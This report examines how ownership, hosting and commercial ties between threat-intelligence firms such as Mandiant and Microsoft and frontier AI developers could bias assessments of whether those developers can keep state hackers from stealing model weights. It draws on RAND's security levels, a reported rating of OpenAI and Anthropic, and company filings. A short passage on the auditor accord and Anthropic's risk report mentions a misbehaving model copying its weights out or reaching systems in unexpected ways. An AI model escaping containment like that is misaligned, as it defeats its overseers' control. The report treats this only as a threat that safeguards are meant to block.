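# Ownership ties between threat-intelligence firms and frontier AI developers

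## What an assessment against state attackers requires, and who is asking for one

Threat-intelligence firms study computer break-ins and the groups behind them, including groups that spy for governments. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Few companies investigate government hackers as a business, and several of the best known belong to, invest in or do business with frontier developers or the companies that rent them computing power. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and has owned Mandiant, a well-known investigator of state hacking, since 2022.

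The overlap becomes a practical problem when a client, such as the developer's board, an insurer or a government, wants an outside firm or body to assess and report on whether the developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service. The firms that know most about such attackers may have a financial stake in the answer, while firms without a stake may know less.

### What a state would steal

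A state actor is a hacking group that works for a government or takes direction from one. Its most valuable target at a frontier developer is probably the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit US research institute RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's structure, which the thief might work out from the weights. The developer cannot monitor or restrict the stolen model's use.

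RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribing employees, wiretapping, supply-chain tampering and armed break-ins. Strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, a developer can guard its main copy well and still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a weaker server.

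### The RAND security levels

To define how much protection is enough, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill and matched a security level to each. It also set a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures a system at that level would need. One recurring measure is red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's consent to find weak points.

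| Level | Attackers the system can likely thwart | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a yearly internal review |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Mandatory outside reviews; weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An elite outside red team with access to design and code; two independent security layers |
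| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

For espionage, the important boundary is between SL3 and SL4. RAND's description of SL4 covers operations that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred times a year, so even SL4 protects only against a state's routine work. RAND describes SL5 more weakly than the other levels, saying that one could "plausibly" claim that the system would withstand attack. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into requirements, deals mainly with things a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware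 purchases. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot reach SL5 alone, since they also need government counterintelligence.

The scale is rough, as RAND acknowledged, and is not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It is based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. The levels cover only model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for the know-how behind a model, which an engineer can pass on in a short conversation.

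Any claim to have reached a level is also ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, which adopts the "goals and principles" of the RAND levels but not the benchmarks. So "SL3" may mean that a developer has put the listed measures in place, or that someone judges that it could keep out the attackers SL3 describes. The second claim is much harder to test, but it is the one worth paying an assessor to examine.

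### Investigating a break-in and judging a defence

Incident response is the work of finding and removing an intruder after a break-in and explaining what happened. Responders start with logs, malicious files and unusual account activity. Threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks, how and with what tools, gathered from many such cases and from data that customers' machines send back. Large teams also work to stop attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) describes the unit's job as identifying, analysing and stopping threats to Google's parent company and its customers, including those from government-backed attackers.

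A forward-looking assessment is different because there may have been no break-in. The assessor has to judge what would happen if a capable state tried to steal the weights, and whether anyone at the developer would notice. That means reading designs, questioning staff and, if the client allows it, trying to extract the weights. The judgement is hard to check afterwards, because a developer that knows of no theft may have good defences, may not have attracted a serious attempt, or may have lost the weights without knowing it. Because of that last possibility, a thorough assessment includes a search for intruders who are already inside, so the two kinds of work overlap.

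Experience of real state intrusions helps with both. Someone who has followed such groups through other networks knows what they tend to do after they first get in, including which accounts they target, how they hide and how long they wait. A firm with years of case data can compare an odd file or server address at the developer with what it saw elsewhere, and may recognise a trace that a newcomer would not. Public reports are a poor substitute. Many of the national-security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of this kind stay for years before anyone finds them. Someone who learns only from published cases will therefore underestimate the attacker. RAND estimates that eight of the 38 attack methods are likely beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a tester who has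 worked only on criminal cases might never think to try them.

At SL4, RAND requires the developer's security team to have experience with state actors specifically, and adds that this requirement heavily influences how security assessment and red-teaming work. RAND does not quite ask the same of outside assessors, though the requirement could easily be extended to them. This experience has limits, because most past victims held no model weights and RAND's experts were very unsure how feasible the attacks peculiar to AI systems are.

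Some veterans of state espionage work outside the commercial firms, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that developers have begun to recruit them. Hiring them may well improve a developer's defences, but it does not give an insurer or a regulator an outside opinion.

A compliance certificate does not either, at least on this question. To issue one, an auditor compares a company's controls with a published list and confirms that they exist and, in the stricter schemes, that they operated over some period. This is useful, since many break-ins begin with a neglected basic control, but it does not test whether a patient team with undisclosed software flaws and an insider's help could steal the weights. RAND makes certificates one requirement among many. SL3 includes a US government standard for contractors who handle sensitive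 information (NIST SP 800-171), and SL4 includes the strictest federal baseline for cloud services (FedRAMP High). SL4 also requires people to attempt the theft by hand.

### The reported rating of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the fullest retelling, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating. If the rating is right, both companies can probably keep out criminal gangs but cannot count on keeping out a competent state.

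Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has examined the two companies' security, went further, telling the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she wants them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and let fewer employees access sensitive information, and that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that the law should require them to.

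The public cannot tell with confidence who carried out the reviews. Reuters could not verify the report, and EconoTimes mentions RAND only as the author of the scale. Faisal relays a reply from Anthropic, which disputed the paper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is one company's statement through one minor outlet, and it does not establish who reviewed OpenAI. If it is accurate, the reviewers had far less information than the red team that RAND's own SL3 benchmark calls for. Neither account gives a date or a method.

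The rating is better supported than its origin, at least for Anthropic, because the company has conceded much of it. Faisal and Mehta both cite Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together software flaws unknown to the software's makers. It added that no frontier developer meets the bar. SL3 is supposed to cover many insiders, so the concession is consistent with a rating at or slightly below that level.

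### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. In late September they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. By the end of December each company is also to set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors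 to 'monitor model safety'*.

These auditors may never look at espionage. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety". The controls are to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The quoted wording describes a model getting out and does not mention intruders or the theft of weights, so an auditor could fulfil it completely without assessing whether a state could steal the model.

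The Anthropic risk report lists model weight security among the measures for blocking a model that misbehaves, presumably because a barrier that hinders a thief also stops a model from copying itself out. An auditor of model safety might therefore examine some of the same barriers as an assessment against state attackers. A client who wants an opinion on state attackers should still put that in the contract, along with the RAND level to test against, rather than assume that the accord's auditor will supply it.

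### Kinds of tie

Anyone who hires an assessor for that job will have to ask about the assessor's connections, which come in five kinds. One firm can have several kinds at once.

- An ownership tie exists when the assessor and the developer have the same owner, or when the assessor's owner holds shares in the developer. Mandiant's intelligence team sits inside Google Threat Intelligence Group, so it would have this tie in any review of Google's own models.
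- A hosting tie exists when the assessor's owner runs the cloud on which the developer trains or serves its models. Microsoft, which has its own incident responders, became OpenAI's cloud provider in 2019.
- A commercial tie exists when the assessor sells to the developer, buys from it or markets products jointly with it. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) names the security firm Irregular as Anthropic's partner in testing the hacking ability of its models.
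- A shared investor holds shares in both. A venture fund with a stake in a young security firm and another in OpenAI would be a simple case.
- Rivalry exists when the developer under review competes with the assessor's owner, or with a company in which that owner holds shares. Mandiant would be in this position if it assessed OpenAI.

Anyone can look for a tie in a filing or a company statement and date it, but the tie alone does not show that the findings are biased. Showing bias requires further evidence, such as a draft that was softened before publication, a test that the assessor left out, or a different result from a second firm with the same access. The absence of a company-level tie does not rule out bias either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which calls for auditors free of commercial influence, notes that the pool of technical experts is small and that many of them personally hold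 equity in frontier AI companies.

Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND scale, is chief executive of Irregular, which tests models for Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has a commercial tie to someone who helped write the scale used to judge it. Reviews that reportedly applied the scale still rated Anthropic poorly enough that the company disputed the rating, so the tie is not evidence that the scale favors Anthropic.

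## Checking Mandiant, which Google owns

A board that asked who investigates government hackers would probably hear Mandiant's name first. Mandiant's owner, Google, builds Gemini, owns part of Anthropic, and competes with every other developer. Mandiant therefore has some tie to any developer it might assess, though the ties do not all bias its findings in the same direction.

### How Google came to own Mandiant

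Kevin Mandia, a former US Air Force officer, founded Mandiant in 2004. The firm became known for responding to break-ins and publicly naming the governments behind them. In February 2013 it traced years of theft from more than a hundred companies to a unit of the Chinese army. FireEye, which made security products, bought Mandiant at the end of that year.

In December 2020 the combined company, still called FireEye, announced that a state group had broken into its network and stolen the tools its red teams used. Its investigators traced the intrusion to an update of Orion, a network-management program sold by SolarWinds. The intruders had hidden a back door in the update, which about 18,000 organisations had installed, including several US government departments. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Frontier developers have reason to fear a similar attack,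 in which patient intruders come in through a trusted supplier.

FireEye and Mandiant separated in 2021. *Google to buy cybersecurity firm Mandiant for $5.4 billion* (Grant, 2022) reported that FireEye sold its products business for $1.2 billion to a group led by the investment firm Symphony Technology Group, which left Mandiant as a stand-alone company. Microsoft held talks about buying Mandiant but withdrew, reportedly because it doubted that Mandiant's mix of businesses suited its strategy. Google agreed in March 2022 to pay $5.4 billion for Mandiant and announced on 12 September that the purchase was complete (Google, 2022).

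Mandiant would have gained a tie to a frontier developer whether Google or Microsoft bought it, since Microsoft was already OpenAI's investor and cloud provider. This is unlikely to have influenced the deal much, because it closed two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google wanted security services to help its cloud business catch up with Amazon and Microsoft.

### Where Mandiant sits inside Google

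Google kept the Mandiant name and put the firm in Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and sells software to businesses. A Mandiant consultant who assessed Anthropic would work for the same division that rents chips to Anthropic.

Mandiant had more than 600 consultants and 300 intelligence analysts when Google agreed to buy it. The consultants still respond to break-ins and test clients' defences under the Mandiant name. Google merged the analysts with its Threat Analysis Group, which tracked government hackers who targeted Google's users, to form Google Threat Intelligence Group. In 2025 Sandra Joyce, who had led intelligence work at Mandiant, headed the merged group. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, has since founded another security company, Armadin.

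The two sides also share data. In May 2024 Google launched a subscription service that combines what Mandiant learns from its investigations, suspicious files that people upload to Google's VirusTotal service, and what Google sees while protecting users of Gmail and Chrome. Customers can use Gemini to search this data. Few other assessors can draw on so much evidence, which is a good reason to hire Mandiant.

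Under the same arrangement, lessons from one client's case normally reach other parts of the business without the client's name. Leaving out the name protects a frontier developer less well than a bank or a hospital. There are thousands of banks and hospitals but only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an unusual training cluster could be enough to identify its owner.

Mandiant is part of Google Cloud, a separate division from Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. Google's chief executive is the lowest-ranking person with authority over both divisions, so Mandiant consultants do not answer to the people who build Gemini.

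### What Google would gain or lose from a finding

Like any paid assessor, Mandiant may lose a client if its assessment is harsh, or lose its reputation if the assessment is mild and a theft later proves it wrong. The table shows what Google's interests add to these risks.

| Developer | Google's interest | If Mandiant's finding is harsh | If it is mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Owns it outright | Gemini may lose customers, and Google may have to pay for slow, costly changes | Google avoids both but stays exposed to theft |
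| Anthropic | Owns about 13% and rents it computing power, but sells competing models | Google's shares may lose value, while Gemini may gain customers | Google's shares keep their value, and a competitor looks safer |
| OpenAI | Competes with it; has supplied it with cloud services since 2025 | Gemini may gain customers, while Google Cloud may lose one | A competitor looks safer, and Google Cloud keeps its customer |
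| Meta | Competes with it; reportedly signed a cloud contract with it in 2025 | The same as for OpenAI | The same as for OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Competes with it; bought shares in it in 2015 | Gemini may gain customers, while any shares Google still holds may lose value | A competitor looks safer, and any such shares keep their value |

The commercial incentives all favour a mild public finding only when Mandiant reviews Google's own models. Even then, Google has a strong reason to want the truth in private, because it would bear the loss if someone stole Gemini's weights. Mandiant may well be an excellent internal reviewer for that purpose, but an insurer or a government would see only what Google chose to release. Mandiant also could not be the external auditor that Google has agreed to hire, because it is a Google subsidiary.

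### Google's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which required it to publish its dealings with its main backers. The October version of its prospectus left the price and number of shares blank, so the best figure for Google's stake comes from the final version in November. Using that version, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Google would hold 13.4%, or 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83.

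That figure may already be slightly high. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. If the prospectus percentage excludes those shares, Google's stake is now about 13.2% or 13.3%. The 13.7% figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) is out of date because it comes from a filing made before Anthropic set the price.

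Google's percentage stake in Anthropic has changed little since 2025, when court papers first revealed it. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*, Google then held 14% and had invested more than $3 billion. By Lichtenberg's figures, its total investment was about $33 billion after the November sale. Google has invested roughly ten times as much as it had in 2025 but owns slightly less of the company, because Anthropic kept selling new shares to others at rising prices.

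Google cannot use the stake to run Anthropic. All of Google's shares are Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The shares generally become voting shares if Google sells them to an unconnected buyer. A company that the seven co-founders control has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept these terms. According to the 2025 court papers, Google also had no board seat and no right to send an observer.

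Google therefore has no vote it could use to make Anthropic hire Mandiant or suppress an unfavorable report. But Google's financial stake matters more than its lack of votes in judging Mandiant's independence. At the offer price, a fall of less than 4% in Anthropic's shares would cost Google as much on paper as it paid for Mandiant.

A contract also limits Google's stake in Anthropic, although the current limit is uncertain. The 2025 court papers put it at 15%, and *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) repeated that figure in June. EconoTimes reports that Google's November purchase agreement also had an ownership threshold, but does not give its level. If the purchase would have taken Google over the threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note, a form of debt. The 12% limit that appears in some coverage applies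 to Amazon.

### Google's loans and cloud contract with Anthropic

According to Nolan, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion immediately and $30 billion if Anthropic reached certain milestones. The contracts became public in October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets.

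Google has since put about $10 billion of that money into shares at Anthropic's listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explains that any shares Google bought at the listing would reduce the remaining financing by the same amount. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the purchase cut the amount Anthropic could still request, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. If a harsh security report drove customers away, Anthropic might miss a revenue target and lose access to some of the remaining money. Google would keep that cash, but its existing shares would probably be worth less.

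The cloud contract is larger than the remaining financing. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $16.5 billion a year. A bad finding would therefore threaten this income only if it left Anthropic unable to pay or discouraged it from buying more than the minimum. Google also keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

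This hosting tie creates a problem that the shares do not. Anthropic runs its models partly on Google's own chips (TPUs) and partly on hardware from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. A full assessment of Anthropic would have to examine whether a state could get at the weights through Google's data centres, administrators or chips. Mandiant would then be assessing its own parent company, and a poor result could worry every Google Cloud customer. Mandiant would also have to compare Google's protections with those of Amazon, Google's competitor. A client that hires Mandiant for such a job most needs another firm to check the part that covers Google's infrastructure.

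Anthropic has its own reason to withhold information from Mandiant. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their own competing products. It calls the conflicts from its dealings with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". An assessor needs to see network designs, staff access lists and where the weights are stored. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to show all of that to a competitor's employees, and even an unbiased assessor can miss a serious weakness with only partial access.

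A client looking for these ties should read the developer's filings as well as those of the assessor's owner. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November with everything its partners had filed in 2026. Only four of the 18 ties, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX, were named by both sides. Google is not among them even though Anthropic names it prominently, so the gap must be in the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Someone who searched only Alphabet's filings for Anthropic's name could miss one of the largest conflicts in the industry.

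### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

Google would gain most directly from a harsh finding about OpenAI, whose models compete with Gemini for the same business customers. If Mandiant reported that OpenAI could not keep out state hackers, OpenAI could answer that a competitor had written the report. A favourable finding would be easier to believe because it would help a competitor of Google. It would still raise some suspicion, because OpenAI named Google Cloud among its suppliers in July 2025 and Google presumably wants to keep the account.

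Meta also reportedly agreed to a six-year cloud contract with Google, in August 2025, worth more than $10 billion. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's minimum commitment, but it may still create a hosting tie if Meta trains or serves its models on Google's cloud. Both reports are more than a year old, so a client should ask each developer which of its models now run on Google's machines.

Google and the fund manager Fidelity together invested $1 billion in SpaceX in January 2015, for a little under 10% of the company. SpaceX has since bought xAI, whose Grok models compete with Google's Gemini. That purchase and later share issues will have changed Google's percentage. SpaceX's latest filings should show whether Google still holds shares. If it does, Mandiant has both an ownership tie to SpaceX and a rivalry with it.

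With all three companies, access may be a bigger obstacle than bias. The assessor's notes would show how to steal a competitor's most valuable asset, so even a developer that completely trusted Mandiant's consultants might not want those notes on Google's computers.

### What Google promised in 2022

Google knew in 2022 that its purchase of Mandiant might worry customers of other clouds. In *Google + Mandiant*, Kurian (2022), the head of Google Cloud, promised to keep sharing Mandiant's research with organisations, including those "who don't run on Google Cloud", and said Google's security products would keep working across other companies' clouds. Google's press release quoted an executive at the consulting firm Accenture, who praised the two companies' "commitment to multi-cloud".

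Those promises cover who may read Mandiant's research and buy its services, but not its independence. Neither Kurian's post nor the press release contained a promise that Mandiant would report outside Google Cloud, keep its clients' secrets from the rest of Google, or decline work in which Google had a financial interest. Kurian presented merging Mandiant's knowledge with Google's products as the purpose of the deal, which a strict separation would have defeated.

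Google Cloud's general terms offer some protection, since they bar Google from training AI models on customers' data without their permission. This helps protect files a client stores in Google's cloud, but it is less clear whether it covers a consultant's notes from interviews with the client's engineers. A developer would want a clause that settles this, lists who at Google may read the draft report, and specifies whether technical findings may go into Google's threat-intelligence service.

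Critics in 2022 worried mainly about Mandiant's work with Microsoft, which competes directly with Google. *Chronicles Of Mandiant*, a commentary that the market-research company Forrester published on the day the acquisition was announced, pointed out that Mandiant and Microsoft exchanged information about attackers. It warned that the whole industry would suffer if Google ended the exchange. Mandiant's service for watching clients' networks for intruders also worked with Microsoft's security software, Defender.

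When FireEye owned Mandiant, Mandiant's monitoring service and related work long depended on FireEye's products. Forrester argued that Mandiant had lost some of its standing in incident response as a result, mostly to its competitor CrowdStrike. Forrester criticized the tools Mandiant used, but did not accuse it of changing its findings. This still matters for an assessment, because an assessor who works mainly with its owner's tools may recommend them, or may look less closely at areas those tools do not cover.

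Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's chief information security officer, said buying Mandiant would make the security market more competitive. Grant reports that he also suggested it would make Google a more serious challenger to Amazon and Microsoft. Venables may be right, but his comments also confirm that Google saw Mandiant as a way to win business from those companies, which host other AI developers.

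### How Mandiant has behaved since the purchase

Forrester's worst fears do not seem to have come true. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began matching the different names that security firms give to the same hacking groups, and Google's Mandiant team agreed to contribute. Relations between Google and Microsoft are less friendly, and Google's marketing has used a US government report on Microsoft's security failures.

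A more useful test came in 2024, when thieves stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for businesses. Snowflake hired Mandiant and CrowdStrike to investigate. Snowflake runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but its main product competes with Google's BigQuery, so Google might have won customers if Mandiant had blamed a break-in at Snowflake. Mandiant reported in June that every case it had handled came from passwords stolen from Snowflake's customers, and that it had found no sign of a break-in at Snowflake.

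Mandiant thus cleared a competitor of its owner, and CrowdStrike, which had no such owner, supported the conclusion. This is evidence against the idea that Mandiant bends its findings to help Google sell its products, but it is limited because Snowflake was paying for the work and Google also earns money from hosting Snowflake. The thieves were criminals who used stolen passwords, so the case is weak evidence of how Mandiant would judge a company's defences against a state. Selection also limits the evidence, because a company that distrusts Google can hire another firm and never appear in Mandiant's record.

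Google Threat Intelligence Group has also published findings unfavorable to Google. In April 2025 it reported that attackers had used 75 software flaws in 2024 before the makers could fix them. Google's products accounted for 11, second only to Microsoft's 26. Other researchers track most of these flaws too, so leaving out Google's would have been difficult and unwise.

The group's most awkward publication concerned a break-in at Google. On 4 June 2025 it described a gang that phoned companies' employees, posed as technical support and persuaded them to connect a malicious program to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. The gang then copied the records, and demands for money sometimes followed months later. On 5 August Google updated the post to say that the gang had got into one of Google's own Salesforce systems in June.

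That system held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Google reported that the gang had copied data during a short period before Google cut off its access. It described the data as basic business information, most of it already public. Three days later Google announced that it had finished emailing those affected.

The disclosure counts in Google's favour, since its own threat researchers published the news under Google's name, beside their warning to everyone else. But it doesn't show how the company would handle a more serious incident. No model weights were involved, and readers had to rely on Google's own account of how little the thieves took. The story would probably have come out anyway, because Google had to notify the affected businesses and the gang often extorted its victims.

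## Checking Microsoft and Amazon, which host and part-own AI developers

A client who rejects Mandiant because of Google's interests might turn to Microsoft, which has tracked state hackers for more than a decade and whose software runs on most office computers. But Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and a smaller stake in Anthropic, rents computing power to OpenAI, and builds models that compete with both developers' models. Amazon also hosts and owns part of both developers, and its stake in Anthropic is worth more than its stake in OpenAI.

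### What Microsoft's investigators can see

The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center tracks government hacking groups and gives them weather names, such as Typhoon for China and Blizzard for Russia. Microsoft's separate Detection and Response Team (DART) goes into customers' networks after a break-in.

Much of what both teams know comes from Microsoft's own products. Windows computers send Microsoft details of suspicious programs. Its email service scans messages for malicious links, its login service records who signs in to company accounts and from where, and its cloud, Azure, keeps its own records. In its *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025, Microsoft put the total at more than 100 trillion signals a day. That number doesn't mean much, because one routine login can count as a signal, but the variety of the data is valuable. An intruder might trick an employee by email, sign in with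 the stolen password and then copy files from the cloud. Each step can look harmless alone, but Microsoft can sometimes connect them, and it can check whether the same intruder has been in other customers' systems.

This has helped Microsoft find state operations early. It detected new destructive software in Ukrainian networks hours before Russia invaded in February 2022, and warned the Ukrainian government. In May 2023 it exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into infrastructure companies in the United States, including on Guam. The group mostly used administrative tools already on its victims' machines, so it left few malicious files for antivirus software to catch. A defender needs long records of normal activity to notice such a group, and Microsoft has them. Someone trying to steal model weights might well work the same way.

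Microsoft sees much less where customers run their own machines. The company warned in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to 30 June, that it may have "no or limited visibility" into attacks on software that customers host themselves. AI developers train their models on Linux machines, many of them in other companies' data centres. Microsoft's data would therefore probably help more with a developer's email and staff accounts than with its training clusters, unless those clusters are on Azure.

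### Why state hackers attack Microsoft

Many governments and companies use Microsoft's products, which lets it see a lot of attacker activity but also makes it a frequent target. A single break-in at Microsoft can give a foreign intelligence service a way into many of those organizations. Microsoft told investors that state attacks on it may intensify because it publishes what it learns about attackers.

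In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts until one worked on an old test account. The account lacked multifactor login, which RAND expects even at SL1. The group used it to reach the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft said in January 2024 that the hackers had first searched for what the company knew about them. They later used information from the emails to enter some of Microsoft's source-code repositories and internal systems. More than two years later, Microsoft still warned in its annual report that the group could use what it had taken to attack again.

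This incident was separate from the 2023 email breach that led to a US government review critical of Microsoft. Together, the two show that knowing a lot about state hackers does not guarantee good defences against them, even within one company. For a client, the more immediate concern is the security of the assessor's own files. If Microsoft's security staff had a draft listing ways to steal OpenAI's weights, a foreign intelligence service would look for it in their email. A client should ask any assessor where it will keep such a draft, but the question matters more with a company that state hackers attack constantly.

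### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. On 28 October 2025, the two companies announced a rewritten agreement as OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. They announced further amendments on 27 April 2026. The table compares the October terms (OpenAI, 2025) with the newest ones, most of which come from the April announcement (Microsoft, 2026). In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do most of the work people do.

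| Term | 28 October 2025 | Newest terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | Roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion | About 25% in the annual report to 30 June 2026 |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Licence to confidential research methods | Until a panel confirms AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | The April announcement gives no new term |
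| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until a panel confirms AGI | Through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Not covered in the announcement | None |
| Where OpenAI's products run | Azure only for programmers' access to the models; any cloud for some other products | Any cloud, though products normally come to Azure first |
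| OpenAI's cloud purchases | Another $250 billion of Azure services | No change announced |

OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services seems to stand. On 30 October, the French news site 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described the purchases as planned.

These terms can go out of date quickly. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that their own arrangement had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They confirmed that Microsoft's licence was exclusive and that Azure alone would host most programmers' access to OpenAI's models. Two months later they ended both exclusive arrangements. An assessor that declared its ties accurately in February would have needed to correct the declaration by May.

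Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has become much more valuable, although it is now a smaller percentage of the company. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a sale of new shares in November. An $11 billion sale at that valuation would reduce Microsoft's percentage only slightly. If Microsoft still holds about 25%, its stake is worth roughly $310 billion, more than twice the October 2025 figure. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would then reduce the stake's value on paper by about $3 billion.

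Microsoft's balance sheet leaves out most of the value of its stake in OpenAI. Microsoft accounts for the stake by the equity method, which here tracks what it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets at book value. At the end of June, Microsoft valued all its equity-method holdings together at $12.0 billion. That is close to the $11.9 billion it had paid into OpenAI, out of $13.0 billion promised, but less than a twentieth of what the stake would be worth at November's price. To measure an ownership tie, a client should multiply the percentage by the latest share price or valuation rather than copy the figure in the accounts.

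### Microsoft's income from OpenAI

OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) shows that this income has since grown, citing $10 billion in the filing for the three months to 30 September. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising.

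OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business is much higher. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, estimated that OpenAI may account for 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The figure is rough because it uses one quarter's growth rate to estimate AI revenue for the year. Even if the true share is only half, Microsoft's AI business depends heavily on OpenAI's ability to keep paying.

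OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under the April terms, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If a harsh security report cost OpenAI a billion dollars of sales, Microsoft would lose $200 million in payments. The total payments are capped, so Microsoft would lose less if OpenAI reached the cap anyway, but the companies have not published the cap. OpenAI has also promised to buy Azure services. A bad report would affect that income less, because OpenAI would still have to buy the services unless it ran short of money or renegotiated.

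### Anthropic and Microsoft's own models

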